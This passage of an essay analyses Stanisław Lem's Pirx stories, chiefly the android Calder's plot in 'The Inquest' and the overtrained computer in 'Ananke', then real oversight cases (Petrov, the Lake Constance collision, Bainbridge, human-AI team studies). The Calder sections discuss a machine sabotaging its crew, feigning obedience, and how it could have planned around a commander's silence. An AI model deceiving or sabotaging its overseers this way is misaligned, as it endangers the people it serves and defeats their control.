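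Oramus writes simply that Pirx does not know what to say, and this fits more of the evidence. Sobota allows that Pirx may have followed a brilliant intuition or may have frozen, and thinks the closing words point towards freezing. Freezing would also be in character, since Pirx has found acting easier than speaking ever since "The Test". Near Saturn, Calder is at the controls, so Pirx, as commander, can act only by speaking.

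Pirx would be cleverer if he kept silent on purpose, and he knew enough to do so. Burns had told him what nonlinears are bad at, and he had been warned in the letter that somebody on board despised people. Oramus writes that Pirx tries to "tune in" to the nonlinears' minds and predict their moves, although he feels dishonest about it. She credits the modest Burns with helping Pirx to defeat Calder, which suggests that Pirx used what he had learned. If so, he could have guessed that Calder needed an order and refused to give one.

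If so, the closing sentence is untrue, and Pirx had little reason to lie. A commander who had outwitted a murderer would have good reason to say so, particularly when a court wanted to know why he had given no order. Pirx instead admits to indecision, a professional fault, and people seldom invent a story that makes them look worse than the truth. Burns's remarks more probably helped Pirx afterwards, when he had to explain why such a capable pilot had broken down.

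Jarzębski's explanation falls between a deliberate tactic and a blank mind. He thinks Pirx isn't a systematic thinker but has extraordinary intuition. As a dreamer, Pirx can escape established patterns of thought and so grasp a whole problem at once. He could then have sensed that any order would be wrong without being able to say why. The closing sentence doesn't rule this out, but it would be hard to confirm, because an intuition to do nothing would look the same as having no idea, to others and perhaps to Pirx himself.

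Jarzębski also says that all of Pirx's successes depend on chance, and that naivety saves Pirx in "The Inquest" (which Jarzębski's translator calls "The Trial"). Yet Jarzębski says that all of Pirx's tests end well, which chance doesn't usually produce. Pirx does fail, for instance when he loses the alien ship in "Pirx's Tale". Lem decided every outcome and could make Pirx as lucky as he liked.

After Pirx's silence on the Saturn flight, the crew still needed luck to get home. By giving no order, Pirx withheld what Calder needed. Calder then had to blunder badly enough to destroy himself without destroying the ship, and there had to be human pilots on board who could take over. If Calder had been the only pilot, Pirx's silence might have led to the deaths of the whole crew a little later.

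So Pirx probably froze, partly because every order he could think of would have hurt somebody, and Calder's mistakes did the rest.

### The case Calder had not prepared for

Sobota omits plot details for lack of space, and summaries disagree about which order Calder wanted, so the orders in the table below are a reconstruction. It follows Sobota's claims that, whatever Pirx chose, only people would die and he would be blamed.

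| What Pirx does | What happens to the people | What the ship's records show | Does it serve Calder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders Calder to complete the mission at any cost | The acceleration kills them | The commander put the mission before his crew | Yes |
| Orders Calder to escape at full power | The acceleration kills them | The commander chose the manoeuvre and the pilot obeyed | Yes |
| Orders Calder to escape gently | The ship doesn't get clear in time, and they die in the damage | The commander asked for too little | Yes, if the nonlinears can still save the ship |
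| Tells Calder to do what he thinks best | Calder picks a manoeuvre that kills them | The commander gave up the decision and the pilot made it | Partly |
| Says nothing | They survive because Calder blunders | The pilot acted without an order | No |

A commander might naturally have told an excellent pilot like Calder to do what he thought best. That would have given Calder much of the protection he wanted, although he would still have had to explain his choice. So Pirx did better by saying nothing than he would have by showing trust.

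Calder had no plan for Pirx's silence. He resembles a program that reads a form with boxes for "yes" and "no" and crashes when both are blank. This isn't a limit on what machines can do, since a careful programmer would add an instruction for the blank form. Calder could have prepared a request to use after three seconds without an answer, warning aloud that the ship was about to hit the rings and asking for permission to use full power. That would have sounded like good seamanship. The makers of the next model, or another hostile nonlinear, would learn from the inquest exactly what had been missing, so Pirx's hesitation might beat this plan only once.

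Calder could also have foreseen the hesitation, since a commander's reluctance to speak is one of the likelier outcomes when every order kills somebody. According to Oramus, the nonlinears had even noticed the trait behind it, because people strike them as schizophrenic for being able to pursue several contradictory aims at once. Calder would not need sympathy to see that a man who wants both to save his ship and to spare his crew may do neither for a while.

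### Too logical or too proud

In the 1977 article, Jarzębski describes Calder as a whole team of specialists in one body. Nobody can defeat him by logic, but he loses because he thinks too logically himself and "cannot understand irrational action". This is the best-known explanation of the ending, but it has two weak points. Pirx's silence was not especially irrational, given the choices he had. And a logical mind can predict illogical behaviour, just as traffic engineers can design junctions for drivers who look the wrong way without making that mistake themselves.

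Jarzębski later explained Calder's fall differently in "Pirx i sekrety człowieczeństwa" ("Pirx and the Secrets of Humanness"), his afterword to the Polish collection. There he argues that human traits destroy Lem's robots, a view Oramus summarises. He thinks Calder loses because pride and contempt have made him too much like people, whereas in the article he had blamed Calder's defeat on his being too unlike them.

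The two explanations fit together if Calder's pride led to the plot and his inflexibility made it fail. A nonlinear without pride might have simply behaved well on one short flight, but Calder wanted a spectacular demonstration. Contempt may also explain the gap in his plan, since he had no interest in studying the human decency he despised. He expected a commander to give orders, and it seems not to have occurred to him that a man might be too slow or too soft-hearted to do so.

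If this is right, Calder's mistake came more from contempt than from logic, and a different android might not have made it. Oramus points out that nonlinears differ from one another as people do. Burns understood his own limits and might have planned for a commander who said nothing.

Calder's pride does the most damage to Pirx's argument from weakness. Pride is a human defect, so it belongs in the sum of defects that Pirx calls humanity. In this crisis, Calder's pride helps to kill him, while Pirx's indecision helps to save the crew. Having defects was not an advantage in itself, and Pirx counts only the defect that helped.

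Jarzębski sees no real paradox in weakness turning into strength. He compares Lem's people with Sartre's, who never match their ideal image of themselves. Because they are always unfinished, they can accept a world that is also unfinished and that changes in ways no computer program provides for. This plausibly describes people who adapt well, but on this flight it fits the human pilots better than Pirx. The pilots coped with a situation nobody had planned, while Pirx, their commander, sat and said nothing.

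### When hesitation would pay

Invented figures can show how often a commander would have to meet somebody like Calder before hesitation became a good habit. Suppose every emergency is either an ordinary fault or sabotage. A prompt order always deals with an ordinary fault but always fails against sabotage, because the saboteur has planned for it. Hesitation always defeats sabotage but loses the ship in 5 per cent of ordinary emergencies, because a leak or fire gets worse while the commander thinks.

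Let *p* be the share of emergencies that saboteurs cause. Prompt commanders then lose their ships in a fraction *p* of emergencies, and hesitant ones in 0.05 × (1 − *p*). Hesitation pays only if

*p* > 0.05 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 0.048.

Sabotage must therefore cause more than about 4.8 per cent of emergencies, or one in twenty-one.

| Sabotage as a share of emergencies | Ships lost per 1,000 emergencies with prompt orders | Ships lost per 1,000 emergencies with hesitation |
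|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 50 |
| 4.8% | about 48 | about 48 |
| 10% | 100 | 45 |

The example is generous to Pirx because it assumes that hesitation always works against a saboteur. If only half of all saboteurs blundered as Calder did, hesitation would be the better policy only when sabotage caused more than about 9 per cent of emergencies. If only a quarter did, the figure would rise to about 17 per cent. The more the outcome at Saturn depended on luck, the more common sabotage would have to be to justify Pirx's habit. Hesitation would probably also lead to failure in far more than 5 per cent of ordinary emergencies near the rings, where seconds count.

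Calder's plot is the only sabotage by a machine in the stories discussed so far. Pirx's other troubles come from a fly, faulty equipment, a collision with meteors and a damaged robot. But the calculation applies to any emergency in which the obvious prompt response is wrong, not only to sabotage. The pilots who chased the false object in "On Patrol" responded sensibly to what they saw and died as a result, and a little hesitation would have helped them. Counting such cases raises *p*, perhaps above the threshold for pilots who rely on their instruments. On the other hand, Pirx would have failed "The Test" if he had hesitated over the last turn away from the Moon.

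A commander can also do better by not treating every emergency the same way. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sabotage causes 1 per cent of emergencies, and that a threatening letter comes before half of the sabotage but only 2 per cent of ordinary faults. Out of 10,000 emergencies, 100 are sabotage, and letters come before 50 of those and 198 ordinary faults. Commanders who always give prompt orders lose 100 ships, and those who always hesitate lose 495. Those who hesitate only after a letter lose about 60 ships, 50 to sabotage without a warning and about 10 to hesitation over ordinary faults.

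A letter gave Pirx good reason to slow down on this flight, but he credits his indecision instead, and he would have been indecisive in an ordinary fire too. The figures favour suspicion that responds to evidence and count against being slow by nature.

They also treat the amount of sabotage as fixed, although a saboteur, unlike a meteor, can adapt to how the commander behaves. If all commanders learned to hesitate, the next Calder would arrange an emergency in which hesitation was fatal.

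### A lecture or a robot revolt

Kirkus Reviews complained that "The Inquest" and "Ananke" were "not so much fiction as rather pedantic reflections on the nature of artificial intelligence". The complaint has some basis in "The Inquest", where Pirx sets out the problem in the middle of the voyage and announces the solution at the end. A subtler writer might have left out the announcement. But without Pirx's reflections, readers couldn't check his solution against the problem, and the story would only be about a villainous robot that loses.

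Marek Piestrak's 1979 film of the story, a Polish and Soviet Estonian co-production, moves some way in that direction. The ship must send a probe through the Cassini Division, a gap in Saturn's rings. According to the Berlin film festival's page *Test pilota Pirxa*, Pirx realises how volatile his mission is only when he narrowly escapes an attempt on his life. A rival company is behind the attack, so the plot has human villains as well.

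The film also alters what Calder does. In one account, he ignores Pirx's orders and attempts a manoeuvre that would expose the men to deadly acceleration, and Pirx outmanoeuvres him. If Calder is willing to disobey, he no longer needs an order from Pirx, and Pirx's silence matters much less. Other summaries still credit the commander's indecision. *Pilot Pirx's Inquest*, a page from Tallinn's film festival, PÖFF, states that the robots "don't want to become mass-produced items", whereas Lem's Calder schemes to make his kind indispensable. The page adds that when the android turns on its creator, people can rely only on their conscience, which puts the film closest to the reading that decency saves the crew.

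The film won the main prize at the Trieste science fiction festival in 1979 and sold well, though many critics have ranked Piestrak's films among the worst ever made in Poland. The Cinematheque's *Lem 2021* (2021), a programme of Lem films, quotes Eva Näripea of the Estonian Academy of Arts, who calls the film "an intriguing combination of ideas and images" and a true cult movie.

The Polish film critic Krzysztof Loska objects that Piestrak turned Lem's question about what makes people human into a familiar tale of robot rebellion. He is right about the change in emphasis, because Pirx's question occupies his thoughts and a film has to give viewers something to watch. But Piestrak did not invent the rebellion. Jarzębski writes that Lem's own Calder aims at ruling the world, and the letter is already a manifesto for it. Lem also gave Pirx a closing sentence that explains the revolt's defeat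 by human decency, so a film-maker who wanted a simple contest between good people and a bad machine only had to accept Pirx's explanation.

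## "Ananke": a ship's computer that learned its trainer's compulsion

The computer in "Ananke", the last of the Pirx stories, kills a crew without any plot like Calder's. Pirx is on Mars when the Ariel, a ship of the newest type, crashes while landing, and he joins the commission that investigates. According to Culture.pl, the computer had many times more work than it could handle at the crucial moment. Pirx suspects the people who prepared its program.

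One of them is Cornelius, a retired commander under whom Pirx once served, and a perfectionist who tormented his crew over trifles. Pirx, now in his late thirties, has noticed that doctors push pilots into retirement before they turn fifty, however hard the pilots resist. According to TV Tropes, this helps him see why Cornelius stopped flying. Doctors had diagnosed Cornelius with an obsessive-compulsive disorder, which he already had when he commanded Pirx. His next employers thought the same meticulousness would make him a good trainer for ships' computers.

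Pirx sends Cornelius the message "Thou Art the Man", the title of an Edgar Allan Poe detective story that he knows Cornelius has read. Pirx signs it as a member of the commission investigating the Ariel disaster. Cornelius accepts responsibility for the deaths and shoots himself.

The reviewer for Kirkus Reviews called "Ananke" a "talky, motionless analysis" of a computer that "went neurotically haywire". The crash comes early, and most of what follows is reasoning. But it is one of the two Pirx stories that Lem still liked. Oramus reports the critic Piotr Krywak's view that much of Lem's science fiction follows the conventions of the detective story. "Ananke" departs from them in that the culprit seems not to know he has done any harm until the detective writes to him.

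### The title

*Ananke* is Greek for necessity, and it can also mean force or constraint. The Greeks also imagined necessity as a goddess. In Plato's *Republic*, the spindle that turns the heavens, including the planets, rests on her knees.

Psychiatrists derived the adjective "anankastic" from "Ananke" to describe people who feel compelled to check, count or put things in order. Polish doctors still use the term *osobowość anankastyczna* for what English-speaking doctors call "obsessive-compulsive personality disorder". A Polish reader who knows the term can therefore recognize the diagnosis before Pirx does, while most English readers see only a Greek word.

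Summaries of the story differ on what is wrong with Cornelius. TV Tropes names obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which unwanted thoughts drive a person to repeat actions that he often knows are excessive. Culture.pl mentions an obsessive-compulsive personality, a different condition in which a person is rigidly perfectionist and usually believes that his way is right and that other people are careless.

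The personality disorder explains the crash better, because a trainer who considered his rituals good practice would teach them, while one who was ashamed of them might try to keep them out of his work.

### How the habit got into the computer

In Lem's novel *Eden* (1958), which begins with the sentence "There was an error in the calculations", a rocket also crashes because of a computer. *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025), a presentation on Lem and cybernetics, points out that the machine plotting the course could not itself make a mistake. The rocket crashed because the machine received wrong data. In the later "Ananke", the machine can go wrong even with correct data, because it has learned how to work from a person.

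Lem had known about learning machines for about twenty years. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, describes how Lem taught himself English by working through the American mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1948 book *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. Majewski also quotes Wiener's remark that certain machines, like the higher animals, can change their behaviour based on past experience. Such a machine depends on the experience its trainer gives it, and Cornelius trained the Ariel's computer.

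Cornelius set the computer tasks, and it came out of training with a habit of doing many things that were only marginally relevant to flying the ship. The plot doesn't show how the training produced this habit, but a reader can reconstruct the steps.

If the computer leaves out a reading that Cornelius would have taken during a practice landing, he corrects it, and it takes the reading next time. If it takes a reading that has no bearing on the descent, he doesn't correct it, because he would have taken that reading too. His corrections therefore only ever add checks.

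The computer cannot tell which corrections are useful. Cornelius objects in the same way to a missing fuel reading and a missing storeroom thermometer reading, and only someone who already knew what matters in a landing could tell that the second objection came from his unease. A healthy trainer would sometimes have told the computer that it had checked enough, but Cornelius never did.

An engineer who inspected the computer might find nothing wrong, because each check is harmless by itself and could be justified. The employers, too, would see only a very careful computer. Its habit of checking is silent, so it is harder to notice than Terminus's tapping of the dead crew's words, which Pirx could hear.

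### Why practice did not reveal it

The Ariel's computer must have landed safely many times in a simulator, or nobody would have installed it. Invented figures show how it could pass every test and then fail on Mars. Suppose the computer can do 100 units of work a second. Landing calculations take 60 units and normal checks take 20, which leaves 20 to spare if the trainer was ordinary. Cornelius's training adds up to 70 units of compulsive checks.

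| Situation | Flight calculations | Normal checks | Compulsive checks | Total (capacity 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real landing, ordinary trainer | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Quiet flight, trained by Cornelius | 5 | 20 | 70 | 95 |
| Practice landing, trained by Cornelius | 60 | 20 | 15 | 95 |
| Real landing, trained by Cornelius | 60 | 20 | 70 | 150 |

On the long flight to Mars there is little to calculate, so the computer has capacity for all its checks. In the simulator the calculations are as heavy as in a real landing, but compulsive checking does little harm because there is less to check. Simulator builders reproduce the instruments they expect to matter. A real ship has many more, and its hull shakes and heats up, so readings disagree slightly and each disagreement prompts another check.

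The testers could have noticed that the computer was working at 95 units when 80 would do. But they probably looked at whether the simulated ship landed safely. It did, so they had no obvious reason to measure the computer's spare capacity.

At a real landing, the shortfall grows with time. Each second brings 150 units of work, and the computer completes 100. If it works in order of arrival, after 30 seconds it has done 3,000 units, which is the work that arrived in the first 20 seconds. It is then steering by readings that are 10 seconds old. A ship descending at 50 metres a second would be 500 metres lower than the computer calculates.

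The order of the work matters as much as the amount. If the computer always did the flight calculations first and the normal checks next, these would take 80 units, most of the compulsive checks would go undone, and the ship would land safely. So the overload is deadly only if the computer ranks a storeroom thermometer equally with the altimeter. That would be a natural result of training by Cornelius, since people who served under him suffered from his refusal to treat some details as less important than others.

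A real spacecraft survived a milder computer overload two years before Lem published "Ananke". During the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969, a radar not needed for the descent took up more than a tenth of the computer's time, and the computer raised a series of alarms because it could not finish its work. Its programmers had ranked its jobs by importance, so it dropped the less important ones and kept steering, and the astronauts landed.

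Lem may have found the idea of a neurotic overload in the chapter on mental illness in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Wiener compares the brain to a network that can carry only so much traffic, and suggests that circulating worries can occupy so many channels that normal thought suddenly has no room. "Ananke" reverses the comparison by giving a calculating machine a person's worries. This is a guess, but Lem had read the book unusually closely.

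### A flaw that kills

In "The Inquest", Pirx looks for a situation in which human weakness would do better than inhuman perfection, and he thinks he has found it in his own indecision. "Ananke" is the strongest counterexample in the series. The computer is neither malicious nor damaged, but Cornelius's disorder, which everyone responsible mistook for thoroughness, destroys the ship.

"Ananke" also gives better support than the earlier stories to Jarzębski's view that human traits destroy Lem's robots. The human traits of Aniel and the Setaur may exist only in Pirx's interpretation, whereas the Ariel's computer has the compulsion of a particular man, and counting its checks would show the effect.

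A defender of Pirx's argument could reply, with some justification, that Cornelius's perfectionism killed the crew and that a little human sloppiness would have saved them. But that perfectionism is itself human under Pirx's definition of humanity as the distance between our ideals and what we manage to achieve, because Cornelius wants complete certainty and can never feel that he has it. If Pirx counts his own indecision as a human shortcoming, he must also count a disorder that keeps Cornelius from ever being finished with a decision.

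Cornelius commanded for years without wrecking his ships because a captain can worry about only a few things at once, gets tired, and has to leave much of the checking to other people. Pirx flew with him and survived. A junior officer ordered to repeat a pointless inspection for the fifth time may wait a few minutes and report that he has done it. Pirx, who according to TV Tropes says in this story that "Rules are not sacred to me", would have been likely to do so. Such disobedience would have kept the captain's compulsion from using up the crew's time, but the computer carried out every check.

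The defenders are partly right, since a crew's slackness may have protected it from a captain's rigidity. But that protection came from having several people with different faults on board. Pirx's argument was about human weakness in general, while in the Ariel's computer one man's weakness operated without anyone else's to limit it.

Cornelius could command only one ship at a time, but a company could install the computers he had trained, with the same compulsion, in a whole fleet. A spare computer with the same training would add little protection. If two computers with unrelated faults each failed on one landing in a hundred, both would fail together on only one in ten thousand, and the spare would nearly always save the ship. But if both had learned the same habit, the conditions that overloaded one would overload the other.

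His employers had some reason to think the appointment safe. The doctors had decided that Cornelius was unfit to fly, where his slowness could kill people directly. A trainer has no ship to endanger and can take as long as he likes. But his employers wrongly assumed that he would not pass his disorder on to the computers he trained.

### Was Pirx right or lucky?

Pirx has little to go on. He knows that the computer was overloaded and who trained it, and he remembers what that man was like as a captain. An equipment fault could also have overloaded the computer, or the designers might have given it too little capacity. But the computer was busy with sensible, unimportant checks, which supports his suspicion of the trainer. Such checks look like somebody's habit, whereas a broken part would be more likely to produce nonsense.

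Invented figures can show how much the memory of Cornelius should change Pirx's mind. Suppose he at first thinks there is a one in fifty chance that a trainer's habit caused the overload. If he is right, he is bound to find a trainer with such a habit. If he is wrong, perhaps one trainer in a hundred would have the habit by coincidence. Finding such a trainer would then raise the odds that he is right from 1 to 49 to 100 to 49, or about two chances in three. That is enough to justify an investigation, but not a verdict.

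Cornelius accepted the blame, but his confession is weaker evidence than it would be from most people. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often feel responsible for harm they didn't cause, and even a healthy trainer might blame himself after a computer he had prepared killed a crew. If Cornelius was certain to accept the blame when guilty and had an even chance of doing so when innocent, his confession raises the probability that Pirx was right only to about four in five.

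The commission could have run a much better test. It could have taken another computer that Cornelius had trained and one with a different trainer, given each a simulated landing with a real ship's full set of readings, and counted how many checks each made. This would have shown whether the habit existed without depending on what Cornelius said or felt.

So the inference was sound as far as it went, and Pirx was probably right, but he was lucky to know what he did. Any commission might have traced the crash to an overloaded computer, and any clerk could have supplied the trainer's name, but the name meant something to Pirx because he had served under Cornelius. If Cornelius had trained his crews somewhere else, Pirx might have been as puzzled as the rest. Jarzębski's general remark that Pirx's successes rest on chance and an extraordinary intuition fits this case fairly precisely, since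 Pirx knew Cornelius by chance and intuitively connected his memory of him with the crash.

It is less clear that the case needed a flawed man. A tidy, disciplined investigator who had served under Cornelius would have had the same facts, but he might not have remembered the captain in the same way. Boerst, the model cadet of "The Test", would probably have satisfied such a captain and thought him strict. A forgetful dreamer would have been in trouble every day, and would know from experience that satisfying one of the captain's demands only led to the next. Pirx's faults may have helped him by making him one of the people who suffered most from Cornelius's compulsion. Even so, he took about twenty years to recognise it as an illness.

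### "Thou Art the Man"

In Poe's 1844 story, a respected citizen murders his friend and plants evidence against the friend's nephew. The narrator suspects him and packs the corpse into a wine crate with a spring, so that it sits up when the lid comes off at a party. The narrator then throws his voice so the dead man seems to speak the words of the title. The murderer confesses at once and drops dead.

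Pirx chose this text knowing that Cornelius was ill and familiar with its contents. The message therefore told Cornelius that he had killed people and reminded him of a story in which the guilty man doesn't outlive the accusation. The words come originally from the Bible, where the prophet Nathan says them to King David, who has arranged a man's death in order to take his wife. David repents and goes on living, but Pirx could not count on Cornelius to think of David, because he was alluding to Poe.

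Pirx may not have wanted Cornelius to die. His private message, in a code the two men shared, spared Cornelius a public accusation and gave him the chance to come forward himself. An innocent man might only have been baffled by it. If other ships with computers Cornelius had trained were about to land, a quick answer could also have saved their crews, whereas a commission might have argued for weeks.

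But Pirx could have asked Cornelius how many checks he had taught the computer to make, without accusing anybody. The question would have been just as quick, and Cornelius was the person best able to answer it. The other ships, if there were any, could have stayed in orbit in the meantime. Pirx's signature accurately identified him as a member of the commission, but it made things worse by lending the commission's authority to what was still one member's idea.

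The four-word accusation was also too simple, because it blamed only Cornelius when others had a part in the crash. Unlike Poe's murderer, who planned his crime, Cornelius conscientiously did the job he was paid to do. His employers had chosen him for his meticulousness, and the people who certified the computer had approved the result. Doctors had found his disorder, but TV Tropes notes that nobody seems to have treated it, although he was a private man and may have refused help. Pirx had seen the symptoms himself and thought only that his captain was difficult.

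Pirx has been sorry before, for the Setaur and perhaps for Terminus, but he could not be sure that either robot could be wronged. Cornelius, as a man, certainly could be. If Pirx was right about the computer, he told an ill man a terrible truth in a cruel form. If he was wrong, he drove an innocent man to suicide. By the invented figures above, the chance of that was about one in five, and he could not rule it out when he sent the message.

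Cornelius's death also removed the person who knew best which other computers he had trained and what he had taught them to check.

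## How far real human overseers behave like Pirx

In Lem's stories, the instruments Pirx doubts turn out to be wrong, but real overseers sometimes doubt instruments that are right. In 1983 a Soviet officer rightly disbelieved a missile alarm and may have prevented a nuclear war. In 2002 an airliner's crew went against an automatic collision warning, and 71 people died.

### Petrov and the five missiles

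On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow, where computers searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. The system was meant to give the Soviet side a few extra minutes to decide whether to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*).

Shortly after midnight, Petrov's screen turned bright red and the system reported one missile, then four more. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. Tensions were high that month because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

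For a while Petrov did nothing. "I couldn't move," he recalls in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), comparing the feeling to sitting on a hot frying pan. He resembles Pirx near Saturn in this, but he recovered and reported a false alarm, whereas Pirx never found anything to say during his crisis.

Petrov's main reason for judging the alarm false, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that he expected the United States to open a war with a barrage big enough to cripple the Soviet Union, and five missiles could not do that. He also distrusted the satellites, which were fairly new. Ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual. But it could have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so the lack of a radar detection meant little at first and more as time passed. The satellite system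 had malfunctioned. The website bad.technology's *The Petrov Incident* attributes the alarm to sunlight.

Petrov could draw more from the number of missiles than the computer that counted them, because he knew what an attack was supposed to look like. Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that in such a tense month he gave an alarm one chance in ten of being genuine, that a real attack would begin with only five missiles one time in a hundred, and that a faulty system would show about that many half the time. The odds of a real attack then fall from 1:9 to 0.01:4.5, or about one chance in 450.

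Several accounts nevertheless attribute the decision to a gut feeling. Both descriptions may be true, since he gave his reasons in interviews long afterwards, and a man who can't move from his chair is probably not working through an argument step by step. The reasons are good even if the gut feeling came first. Pirx's explanation of his silence at Saturn is weaker, because "sluggish decency" gave him no information about what Calder was doing.

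It is less certain that Petrov saved the world. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* says that people credit him with preventing a mistaken retaliation. But if he had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and some of them might have noticed that five missiles were too few for a real attack. He removed a danger, but nobody can now measure how large it was.

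### Two commands over Lake Constance

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with the same equipment in other aircraft. If two aircraft come dangerously close, one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre themselves.

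The German accident bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | In the Tupolev | In the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | The pilot begins to descend, and TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot obeys |
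| 33 | The copilot points out the command to climb, and the instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports its descent to Zurich, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb, and the copilot objects again | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

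The Tupolev's crew hesitated. Six seconds after the command to climb, the pilot pulled back on the control column, and the descent stopped getting steeper. A second later the controller repeated his order, and the pilot pushed the column forward again. The controller added that the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on the left. Only the copilot questioned the descent aloud, and he was sitting behind the commander with no official duties on that flight. The instructor, who was in charge, did not doubt the controller.

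Distrust of the machine alone doesn't explain the crew's decision. The controller gave his instruction seven seconds before TCAS issued its command, and the BFU investigators assume that the crew would otherwise have followed TCAS. The crew's manuals were unclear about which to follow. One passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, while another called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions and suggested that TCAS would help if the crew lost contact with the ground. The pilots had taken a course on TCAS but had never practised with it in a simulator.

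The controller was working two stations alone while his colleague rested, a night-time arrangement that managers had tolerated for years. Technicians were working on the radar system, and he did not have the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone system was also off, and he lost time trying to call a nearby airport about a late arrival. After giving the Tupolev its order, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to the other station.

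If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They would also have missed each other if the Boeing had ignored TCAS and stayed level, with the Tupolev passing about 1,100 feet beneath it. They collided because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed a controller who didn't know what TCAS had instructed. The investigators conclude that TCAS makes sense only if every crew complies with it. Pirx usually has only his own ship to consider when he doubts an instrument, but a pilot who departs from a coordinated manoeuvre also makes that manoeuvre useless for the people in the other aircraft.

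Petrov had several minutes, a second source of evidence and some information that his computer lacked. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds after the first command, and TCAS had more information than they or the controller did, because it was coordinating with the other aircraft. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but it is hard to judge from lights in a dark sky whether another aircraft is descending. Before overruling a machine, an overseer would do well to ask whether he knows something relevant that it can't take into account. Petrov did, and so did Pirx when he suspected his screen in "On Patrol", since two pilots had already vanished there. The instructor in the Tupolev had only the controller's order to go on, and it was out of date as soon as the Boeing began to descend.

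### Skills that decay while the machine works

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), published in the year of Petrov's alarm, describes how automation can make people worse at the job it leaves them. It is mainly about factories and power plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, including taking over when something goes wrong.

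People lose physical skills they don't use. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After months of watching a computer do the work, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. He also takes over only when the process is already going wrong, so he can't easily tell whether an odd response comes from the fault or from his own clumsiness. And he lacks the feel for the plant's current state that manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts.

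Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of her day relied on skills they had learned while working by hand, which the next generation could not be expected to have. Pirx belongs to the generation that learned by hand, and so, presumably, do the human pilots who take over from Calder in "The Inquest". If the corporation had been using androids for twenty years by then, nobody on board might have been able to fly.

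Watching for faults is no easier than taking over. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers may make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

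If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check each decision as it happens. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, as Petrov did when he found an attack of five missiles absurd without being able to check the satellite data. On the Ariel in "Ananke", even this check would have come too late, because every flight before the landing looked normal. Bainbridge noticed a similar problem in automatic controls that make up for a growing fault and so hide it until they can no longer compensate. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

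Bainbridge's remedies depend on how quickly a failure develops. If it takes minutes, a person who practises regularly on the real process or a simulator can work out what is happening. If it takes seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. TCAS falls between these cases because it selects a manoeuvre within seconds but a pilot must carry it out. That makes practice more important, and the Tupolev's pilots had only theoretical training. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training people.

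### Does adding a person improve the result?

The largest body of evidence on people working with AI concerns everyday tasks rather than disasters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI made a suggestion and a human in the loop made the final decision.

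The 370 comparisons used different scores, so the researchers converted each comparison into Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. If scores on a test have a spread of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means an average 2.3 points lower.

| What the comparison covers | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
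| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the better of the two would have done the job better alone. The last two rows matter most for Pirx. People who were better than the machine gained from working with it, but when people were worse than it, the two together did worse than the machine alone.

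In one set of experiments in the review, people sorted bird pictures and looked for fake hotel reviews, using the same procedure and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on both tasks. With birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. With reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, below the AI's own 73. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

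The scores allow a rough estimate of how much better the people could have done. If their mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, both would be wrong on about 12 per cent of the reviews (0.27 × 0.45). Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore score about 88 per cent, 19 points more than the people did. With birds, both would be wrong in about 5 per cent of cases, and the people came within 5 points of the best possible score.

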